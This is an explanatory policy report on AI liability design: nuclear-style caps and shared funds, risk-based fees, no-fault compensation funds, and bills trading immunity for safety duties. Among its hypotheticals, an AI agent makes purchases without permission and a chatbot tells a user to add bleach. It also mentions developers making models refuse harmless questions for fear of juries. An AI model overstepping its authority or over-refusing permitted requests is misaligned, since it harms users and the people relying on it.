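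In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil stressed weighting punitive damages by elasticity. This helps when a company makes a superficial repair, but not when a court never learns that anything went wrong.

One remedy, following Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, is to make concealment cost more than disclosure. Suppose a developer pays $1 billion, half the usual award, if it reports a near miss, and has a 20% chance of being caught if it hides one. The award for hiding it would have to exceed $5 billion for disclosure to be cheaper on average. A developer worth less than that could not pay such an award, so a court would need some other threat, such as criminal penalties for executives.

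A company can also avoid creating the evidence. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi asked mock jurors to judge companies whose products had killed people. Jurors gave companies no credit for having weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, and they tended to punish these companies more heavily when they had placed a higher value on each life. An AI developer that commissioned a careful estimate of its model's catastrophic risk would give the plaintiff a value for N. California's rule about senior managers gives companies another reason for caution, because an engineer's warning is more damaging to the company in court once an executive has read it.

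## Would a liability cap and a shared fund like nuclear power's work for AI?

A shared fund could pay the victims of a $20 billion AI disaster more reliably than lawsuits. But the nuclear power system also limits what the industry owes, and the same limit would give the most valuable AI developers much less reason to prevent the worst disasters.

The American model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Utilities and reactor suppliers had said they could not enter the nuclear business without a limit on liability. In March 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress set the original limit at $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage.

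### Three layers of money

The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the current system's three layers. In the first, the owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of private liability insurance, at an average cost of about $1.5 million in 2025. In the second, if an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the system split the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners owe them only after an accident. The first two layers total about $16.3 billion, including a possible 5% surcharge.

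In the third layer, Congress would decide whether to pay for any further damage, and the owners would owe nothing more. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law does not specify where the extra money would come from. The law also limits retrospective premiums to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full second layer.

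Price-Anderson channels liability to the plant's owner. If another company's faulty valve causes a meltdown, the owner's coverage pays the public. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. After a severe release that the NRC classes as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses, including the argument that it took reasonable care. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because the law gave victims this easier route to compensation in return.

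In 2024, Congress extended the act from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

### What the system has paid, and what the cap is worth

The largest payout followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers had money ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the NRC puts the total at about $71 million, including legal costs.

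That is a good record for a modest accident but weak evidence about a large one. No American accident has exhausted the first layer, so the retrospective premiums remain untested. The waiver of defenses has never applied either, because the NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

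Critics call the cap a subsidy, because plant owners do not pay for the risk above it. Economists disagree widely about its value, and large accidents are too rare to show who is right. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) used the premiums insurers charged for the coverage they did sell to estimate the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year under the law's 1988 amendments. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in that calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. For 95 reactors, these estimates imply a total subsidy of between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year.

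The system may subsidize nuclear power even though, as Trout and colleagues note, the government has so far taken in slightly more from it than it has paid out. A homeowner who received free fire insurance for sixty years would have benefited even if the house never burned.

### Six developers

An AI version might cover six frontier developers. Each would hold a $500 million insurance policy and pay up to $5 billion after a disaster caused by any of them. Together, the responsible developer's policy and the six payments would provide up to $30.5 billion.

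A $20 billion loss would use up the policy and take $3.25 billion from each developer, and victims would receive full compensation. After a $1 trillion loss, the fund would cover only 3%, so someone who had lost $500,000 would get about $15,000 unless Congress added more.

The fund might also have trouble collecting. A smaller developer might not have $5 billion, and a disaster could frighten investors away from all six companies just as their payments came due. Nuclear operators face similar problems. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima. In the United States, limited liability companies came to own some nuclear plants, and *Nuclear Regulation*, a report from Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed the insurance rules for those plants.

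Getting every developer into the fund would also be difficult. The NRC can refuse to license a reactor whose owner lacks coverage, but Congress could not make a Chinese developer of open-weight models join. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer of nuclear coverage. A similar exemption for AI models trained below a computing-power threshold could leave out a dangerous one, because size does not reliably measure danger.

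### The case for copying nuclear power

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes limited, strict and exclusive liability for developers when an AI system causes a catastrophe or easily could have. Under exclusive liability, a form of channeling, the tutoring company would owe nothing if someone used its chatbot to make a nerve agent. An insurer would then need to cover the attack only under the developer's policy, instead of under several companies' policies, and could offer the developer more coverage.

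He defends the cap by arguing that insurance would be unaffordable without one and that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. He also thinks that raising a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work without making them more careful. But if that work is very dangerous, the public may need them to do less of it.

Trout hopes that developers who share the cost of accidents will watch one another. Nuclear operators do this through an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Their mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, sells policies only to the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Once, when a utility's managers had ignored warnings, the institute shared the warnings with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost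 their jobs.

However, making operators share the cost of an accident did not produce this system on its own. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, but Trout acknowledges that operators set up the institute and the mutual only after Three Mile Island. This is why he wants an AI mutual to collect premiums in advance. A law requiring developers to join could also protect them from antitrust suits when they compare safety practices.

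Trout and colleagues' 2026 insurance blueprint adapts these ideas. Insurers and an AI mutual would pay for the first losses from a catastrophe, and the government would pay for losses too large for them to cover. Investors could add money by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a disaster happens. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of coverage in the cyber insurance market, so they would probably be a small part of the total. The government could demand security measures in return for its backing, and could give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous models.

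The blueprint also covers how a disaster could affect everyone else. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks, construction projects stalled and airlines grounded planes because their loans required insurance. Congress responded with a program that shares insurers' terrorism losses. A sudden withdrawal of AI coverage could similarly stop hospitals and banks from using systems that had nothing to do with the disaster. That risk is a good reason to help insurers stay in the market, but doing so does not require limiting what the responsible developer owes.

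### What the cap does to prevention

Weil is one of the blueprint's many authors, but the blueprint states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. In his own work, Weil argues that Price-Anderson makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst disasters because they are the ones who can reduce it.

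The numbers support him when the developer is very valuable. Suppose a developer is valued at $380 billion, as Anthropic was in February 2026, and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Spending $50 million a year on stronger protection for its model weights would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. The table leaves out the premium for the $500 million policy.

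| Rule | Yearly saving from the protection | Worth $50 million to those paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cap | $190 million | Yes |
| Capped fund, developer deciding alone | $2.5 million | No |
| Capped fund, all six developers deciding together | $15 million | No |

Without a cap, the developer could lose everything, so it buys the protection. With the cap, it can lose only $5 billion, so halving the risk saves it very little. Mutual monitoring helps, because the other five developers together save $12.5 million. But even if all six monitored one another perfectly, they would not pay for the protection, although its benefit to society is ten times its cost.

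Bankruptcy already limits the losses of a startup worth $2 billion to less than $5 billion, so the cap would not reduce what it could lose. The fund would provide more money for its victims and give five richer companies a reason to inspect it. Price-Anderson's structure would therefore improve on ordinary liability for the poorest developers, but it would weaken safety incentives most at the richest ones.

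Trout's answer is to set the cap well above what developers could pay. His figure of $200 billion may have been high enough in 2024, but OpenAI was valued at more than three times that in February 2026. Caps in other industries have also become inadequate over time. During BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, federal law generally limited a company's liability for damages, apart from cleanup costs, to $75 million. BP waived the limit and set aside $20 billion, but a less wealthy or less exposed company might not have.

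### Charging for the risk above the cap

A government could instead charge developers for the risk it takes on. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous the resulting model is. Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear operators paid for government coverage because those fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more safely.

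If the government covered everything above $30.5 billion, the developer in the example would owe a fee of about $970 million a year. The developer would buy the stronger protection because it would cut that fee by about $485 million. An accurate fee could therefore restore the incentive that the cap removed.

Setting an accurate fee is the hard part. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay a bonus for answers that prove more common than the respondents as a group predicted. If they predict that 10% of the group will estimate the risk at one in 1,000, and 20% do, everyone who gave that estimate earns a bonus. Under certain conditions, people maximize their expected bonus by answering honestly. A developer would still want a low fee, so the government could ignore its answer when setting that developer's fee.

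Even honest experts could misjudge the chance, and the fee would be $97 million if they put it at 0.01% but $9.7 billion at 1%. Weil's punitive damages depend on the same kind of estimate, but a fee has the advantage of not requiring a lawsuit or a near miss. It could also apply to the risk of human extinction, for which no fund could compensate.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, with a matching formula that favors projects several developers support:

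total funding = (the sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If six developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $30 million, for a total of $36 million. The government would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $6 million. The formula rewards research that competitors agree is useful. Developers could cheat by secretly funding each other's favorite projects, so the government would have to police collusion.

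### A fund without a cap

Weil's second objection is that regulators cannot make up for weak liability in AI as they can in nuclear power. They know how to make a nuclear plant safe and can require the necessary precautions, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. The contrast was less sharp in 1957, when Congress passed Price-Anderson before the country's first full-scale commercial nuclear plant had started operating. Even so, engineers knew that they had to keep the reactor core cool and the radiation contained. AI developers have no similarly complete list of the failures they must prevent.

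A country can have compulsory insurance and shared funding without capping liability. Germany and Japan both make nuclear operators liable without limit. Fukushima showed that unlimited liability does not guarantee that operators can pay or will take care. The plant's owner could not afford the claims, so the Japanese government advanced the money and made other operators contribute. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the accident, when operators already faced unlimited liability. The paper also observes that America's cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can cause.

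The six developers could pay victims from the fund first and then recover the money from the company responsible. After a $20 billion disaster, that company would repay the other five their $16.25 billion. If a $1 trillion disaster bankrupted the company, victims still unpaid should be paid before the fund. This arrangement would pay people quickly, and a valuable developer would keep nearly all its usual incentive to be careful.

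Developers would lose the fixed cap on liability that nuclear companies considered essential. They appear to need it less, since investors have funded OpenAI and Anthropic heavily without it. Tran also questions using public money to underwrite private technological risk when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

She also notes that AI disasters may cross borders. Most people killed in an engineered epidemic would probably live outside the United States, and Congress would have to decide whether an American fund should pay their families. The nuclear precedent offers little help. An international agreement provides extra money for nuclear accidents, but the NRC puts the amount available for a U.S. accident at no more than about $57 million.

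### What routine victims would get

Ellis would get nothing from the six-developer fund for his damaged lungs, because the fund pays only after a disaster. By contrast, Price-Anderson's first layer has no minimum number of deaths, which is why families near Three Mile Island could claim for a few days' living expenses.

Victims of routine AI injuries would need a different kind of fund that handles many small claims without requiring proof of fault. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the vaccine market. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents funds the program. The program lists recognized injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Someone who has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, for example,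 usually does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The program caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000. It has paid more than $4 billion, according to Haykel.

A similar table could work for some AI injuries. Ellis's chat log would show that the chatbot told him to add bleach, and his hospital record would show chlorine poisoning soon afterward. An agent's log could show that the agent bought something without permission. But a log cannot show whether Adam Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, and Derek Mobley could not prove discrimination from his own rejections alone.

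Haykel's report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compares no-fault funds with lawsuits and with immunity for companies that accept safety duties, but it leaves out catastrophes. A fund's main advantages are that it pays quickly and claimants don't have to prove fault. It would also help people who were partly to blame. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a person who is even 1% at fault can lose a negligence claim entirely. Ellis had ignored the label on the bottle, so a jury in one of those places might award him nothing.

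A shared fund need not cost much. Suppose that in one year AI agents make 50,000 unauthorized purchases averaging $200, and chatbots cause 200 poisonings costing $60,000 each. The total is $22 million, or 22 cents for each of 100 million subscribers. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $200 purchase, so the fund would compensate many who now get nothing.

Haykel worries mainly that nobody has good data on how often these injuries happen, that the safest developers would leave a voluntary fund, and that the rest would have less reason to improve. Trout thinks national compensation funds encourage carelessness more than any other kind of insurance and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The Food and Drug Administration must approve vaccines before sale, but chatbots are not regulated that strictly.

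Haykel suggests starting with a small program, perhaps for unauthorized transactions by financial agents, and keeping lawsuits for serious injuries. Several states treat car accidents this way. A fund could also charge each developer according to its own record. Most American workers' compensation insurers do this with larger employers, whose premiums rise when more of their workers get hurt. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi (1990) estimated that workplace deaths would have been as much as a third higher without workers' compensation, so a no-fault system can encourage safety if careless companies pay more. But a fund can only set charges this way if there are enough injuries to compare one company with another. There might be enough unauthorized purchases to do this, but engineered epidemics would be too rare.

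## What happens when developers get immunity in return for safety duties?

Developers that get immunity in return for safety duties have a strong reason to perform those duties but less reason to do more. Typically, a legislature gives a defense against some lawsuits to a developer that lets outsiders audit it, obtains a safety certificate, or publishes details of its models and safety plans. This defense can leave a victim with no claim against the developer at all, whereas the nuclear industry's liability cap only limits how much a plant owner pays.

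### Three strengths of protection

Suppose the AI company in Ellis's case holds a safety certificate, but he can show that it never tested the model on household chemicals. If the certificate gives the company full immunity, often called a safe harbor, the court dismisses his claim against the company and no jury hears about the missing tests. If it creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes the company was careful until Ellis offers evidence that it was not. If the certificate is only evidence, the jury hears about the certificate and the missing tests and decides which matters more.

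That last form is close to existing law, since the 1998 Restatement already lets a jury weigh a company's compliance with safety regulations.

Three bills have proposed immunity, and each would take claims away from different people.

| Bill | What the developer must do | Claims victims would lose | Claims they would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, early 2025 version | Get its model certified by a private body | Injury and property damage of any size | Intentional misconduct |
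| RISE Act (federal) | Publish details of its model and warn of known limits | Errors in work by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals | Claims against the professional; recklessness and fraud by the developer |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a report on its tests | Catastrophes that the developer caused through ordinary carelessness | Harm below the bill's threshold; intentional or reckless harm |

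### Private certifiers in California

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the fullest argument for trading immunity for safety duties. Under the proposal, a government commission would license several private organizations to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of them and submit to a yearly audit. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when other people misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

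Ball compares AI with telephones, electricity and railroads. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He argues that such services have so many uses that a provider forced to pay for every misuse would be paying for the failings of civilization. He thinks foreseeability wouldn't limit this liability, because people use intelligence for everything they do. He imagines someone who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and sells the water, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers do. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise would write the first AI standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. Victims, he fears, would sue the richest company involved even if another was more to blame.

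One important weakness in the comparison with telephones is that a phone company carries words a caller has chosen, while a model itself composes the instructions for making a nerve agent, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also cites estimates that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal vaccine program. That is a good argument for a no-fault fund, but his plan doesn't include one.

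Certifiers that compete for customers might compete by being lenient. Ball would let the commission revoke a careless certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifiers. But if there were only two or three certifiers, revoking one license could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate.

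His shield covers only misuse by others, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over agents that OpenAI was running itself. It also doesn't affect civil rights and consumer protection law, so Derek Mobley's case and the states' suits over ChatGPT's marketing could continue.

California's SB 813 began as a broader version of this plan. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. Fathom hoped to become a certifier, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Certification would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct, even if nobody had misused the model. The committee called this near-total immunity and concluded that it would protect deployers too. In its example, a company puts certified self-driving software in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems, and one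 of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. Ellis would also have lost his claims against both the AI company and the hardware chain.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption of reasonable care that protected only developers. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing evidence that the court found contrary to it. This might have changed very little, because someone suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. By January 2026, the bill's summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) no longer included the presumption. TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

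Governor Gavin Newsom signed what was left of the bill on September 9, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set requirements for "independent verification organizations". Audits are voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a company's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The Consumer Attorneys of California had told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that courts could already give certificates this kind of weight. The Business Software Alliance warned in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that companies would feel pressure to buy audits as a defense in court, and that nobody could tell which standards would count. The complaint about unclear standards is fair, but the pressure to buy audits may be the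 law's most useful effect, since it gives developers a reason to be audited without taking away anyone's claim.

### The doctor, the patient and the RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. The bill would make a developer immune from liability for its system's errors when a licensed professional used the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a "model card" covering its training data, test results and the model's limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the system prompt, which users normally don't see. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing.

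The patient in the earlier example suffered $2 million of harm because an AI summary left out her penicillin allergy. If the startup and the model's developer had both met the bill's conditions, she could sue only the doctor and the clinic. That would often be enough, because the doctor should have checked her record. But if the record ran to 3,000 pages, and a jury decided that a reasonable doctor would have relied on the summary, the doctor and clinic would not be negligent and would owe her nothing. The companies would owe her nothing either, even if they had been careless.

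In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the senator denied that the RISE Act would give developers "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. Drug law similarly lets a manufacturer usually satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor. However, a patient may still be able to sue over the drug's design, while the RISE Act would also protect developers who designed a model carelessly.

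The bill would give a developer 30 days to update its published documents after discovering a new and material kind of failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity for any later harm that the delay caused. But the 30 days would start only when the developer discovered the failure, so a developer that never looked for failures could keep its immunity.

Most of the affected claims concern routine injuries, but there could be exceptions, such as a stadium roof that collapses because an engineer relied on a faulty AI calculation. The immunity extends beyond claims by the engineer's own client, so it could also stop injured spectators from suing the developer. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee.

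### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444 would instead take claims away from victims of the largest disasters. It would protect developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million from liability for "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a weapon of mass destruction or by acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human.

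A developer can claim immunity only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model. When it released the model, it must have published a report summarizing its safety assessments and what it did about the risks they identified.

The protocol has to cover subjects such as testing, danger thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and monitoring after release. But the bill's text, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets no minimum standard for any of these. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and nobody has to approve them. The developer must also disclose "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it could comply by saying it will use none.

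The conditions are weaker still after release. A developer could promise to monitor its model for misuse, stop monitoring a month later and keep its immunity unless a court found that stopping was reckless. The developer also would not need either document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Those routes are more demanding because outsiders could check the developer's work. But complying with another state's "substantially similar" rules would also be enough. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so the biggest companies might have earned immunity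 in Illinois by doing what California already required.

Suppose again that a customer of the tutoring company uses its chatbot to make a nerve agent and kills 150 people. Under SB 3444, the families could not recover from a frontier developer that had met the bill's conditions and been merely careless, even though it was the company best able to prevent the attack and pay for the harm. They could still sue the tutoring company, because the bill protects only companies that have trained a frontier model. If the casualty count were close to 100, the developer's lawyers would also have an odd incentive to show that more people had been seriously hurt, so that the immunity would apply.

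The immunity would not cover some catastrophes. Victims could still sue if an AI coding agent accidentally introduced a bug that shut down hospitals, because a human programmer who made the same mistake would not usually have committed a crime. They could also sue over a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a human hacker used the model's help but directed each step. It is less clear what would happen if a developer lost control of a model it was using only internally, since the bill ties both documents to a model's release.

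### OpenAI, Anthropic and the bill's defeat

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes SB 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. PPC Land (2026) reports that she warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and argued that state laws can work if they lead toward a common federal system. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

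Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which would impose reporting duties. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). "All" was an exaggeration, because victims could still sue over smaller harms and reckless conduct. But the description is accurate for a careless developer facing claims over an engineered epidemic. Anat Lior told Munis that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had intended harm involving AI.

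OpenAI's emphasis then changed. PPC Land reports that the company told Politico it wanted penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York, and later said it did not support the safe harbor. That position is hard to reconcile with Radice's statement, although the reported parts of Niedermeyer's testimony concerned consistent rules rather than immunity.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April 2026 that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Senate extended the committee deadline several times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits.

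### Certainty and paper compliance

The best argument for a safe harbor is that developers can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable. A developer that expects juries to be too harsh may hold back a useful model or make it refuse harmless questions. A legislature can remove some of that uncertainty by specifying the required precautions, and can also get developers to adopt safeguards before the first catastrophe.

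SB 3444 offers less certainty than its supporters suggest. Juries would still have to decide whether a developer had been reckless, and the whole act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A developer could release a model while it had immunity and lose it a year later. Illinois also could not block claims under federal law or prevent other states from applying their own law to their residents' injuries.

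Immunity might also ease Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks, because a developer with immunity has less to fear from its own test results. But the exception for recklessness brings back part of the problem, because recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk. A developer that found its model could help with pathogens and released it anyway would be more likely to lose its immunity than one that had never run the test.

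Certification can also become a substitute for care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which a developer meets the minimum requirements and has little financial reason to look for new dangers. A better design would let a court examine what the developer did. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defense to some data-breach claims if they followed a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. Under SB 3444, a court could ask whether the developer had published a protocol and followed it before release, but not whether the protocol was adequate.

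Legislators may not need to offer immunity to get developers to adopt safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315 and its compulsory audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Ball could reply that a voluntary system adapts faster than a statute, since competing certifiers can try different standards. That supports having private auditors, but it doesn't explain why victims should give up their claims in exchange.

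### Where the safety teams go

Immunity for one kind of harm can also change how a developer deals with the other. Suppose a developer has four safety teams and can't staff a fifth. Each team can work on routine injuries or on catastrophic risk, and each additional team on the same problem achieves less than the one before. Without immunity, the developer expects to pay for all the harm in the table.

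| Team assigned to the problem | Routine harm prevented | Expected catastrophic harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First | $40 million | $50 million |
| Second | $25 million | $30 million |
| Third | $12 million | $15 million |
| Fourth | $5 million | $6 million |

The developer assigns two teams to each problem and prevents $145 million of harm. If a law like SB 3444 removes its liability for catastrophes, moving the two catastrophe teams to routine injuries saves it another $17 million in claims. It then prevents $82 million of routine harm but no longer prevents $80 million of catastrophic harm. Users get a slightly safer chatbot, but everyone faces a greater risk of disaster. A shield for all routine injuries would have the opposite effect. All four teams would work on catastrophes and prevent $101 million of harm, while people like Ellis would lose both their claims and the teams that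 had been protecting them. The RISE Act would encourage this shift, though only for tools that professionals use.

Conditions on immunity can reduce this effect. If immunity required one team working on catastrophes, the developer would prevent $127 million of harm in total. To get back to $145 million, the legislature would have to require two teams, and it would need to know that two was the right number. SB 3444 would leave that decision largely to the developer.

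Ball mentions a variation that reverses the Illinois threshold. Certified developers would have full protection only for misuse that caused less than, say, $500 million of damage or a set number of deaths. Above those limits, they would get a rebuttable presumption or no protection. This would keep more of the pressure on developers to prevent catastrophes, but it would block many of the smaller cases in which Weil wants courts to make developers pay for near misses.

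## Which advocates have backed or opposed liability in state frontier AI bills?

In 2024, AI safety organizations backed a California bill that would have let the state sue developers for carelessness about catastrophic risk. Most of the industry opposed it. Some of the same organizations have since helped pass laws that require safety plans and incident reports but give injured people no new right to sue. Child-safety and consumer groups have sought that right mainly in separate chatbot bills, though a few groups have supported both kinds of bill.

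### SB 1047 and the duty of care

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security California Action. The bill concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Early versions required developers to certify their safety claims under penalty of perjury and let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices even if nobody had been hurt.

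Anthropic, a leading developer, proposed liability as an alternative to regulation. In a July 2024 letter, it objected to penalties before any harm had occurred and asked Wiener to hold developers liable for catastrophes they caused instead. It also asked him to let courts treat the quality of a safety plan as evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

Wiener accepted much of this in August. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener also removed the perjury provision and a proposed state agency, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting another company's model. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

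The remaining liability was substantial. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. Victims could not sue under the bill, but it did not affect their existing claims, and they could have cited its duty of care in a negligence suit.

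OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of startups. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers could not foresee every misuse of their models and would stop sharing them openly if held legally responsible.

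The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in favor of it, so support extended well beyond people who work on catastrophic risk. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he mainly criticized its focus on the largest models, which he thought would overlook smaller ones that could be just as dangerous.

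### Disclosure instead of liability

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had two of the same sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, along with the Secure AI Project, another nonprofit. The bill dropped the duty of care. Large frontier developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 1% of the maximum first penalty under SB 1047 for the model with $1 billion of computing. Employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers, but people hurt by a model cannot sue under the act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

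Two weeks later he signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that does let injured people sue, for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In one session, California gave victims of some routine injuries a new claim and left enforcement of its catastrophe law to the state. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments that it thought had weakened the bill.

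The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, the bill's strictest provision, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Neither version created a right for victims to sue, but both left existing claims in place. The law takes effect in January 2027.

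Gabriel Weil has also worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on separate bills that would make developers liable for more of the harm they cause, according to Munis.

### Two Illinois bills from one sponsor

On February 3, 2026, Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3261, which would have required safety plans for both catastrophes and injuries to children, and SB 3262, which would have let people sue over companion chatbots.

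Illinois SB 3261, as published by the General Assembly, would require large chatbot providers to publish and follow a child protection plan and to report any death or bodily injury of a minor that resulted from a known kind of risk. The attorney general could seek up to $50,000 per violation from a chatbot provider and $1 million from a large frontier developer. The bill neither gives families a right to sue nor rules one out. These provisions are weaker than what Munis reported, which was that the bill would make developers liable if a model caused a child injury or severe emotional distress.

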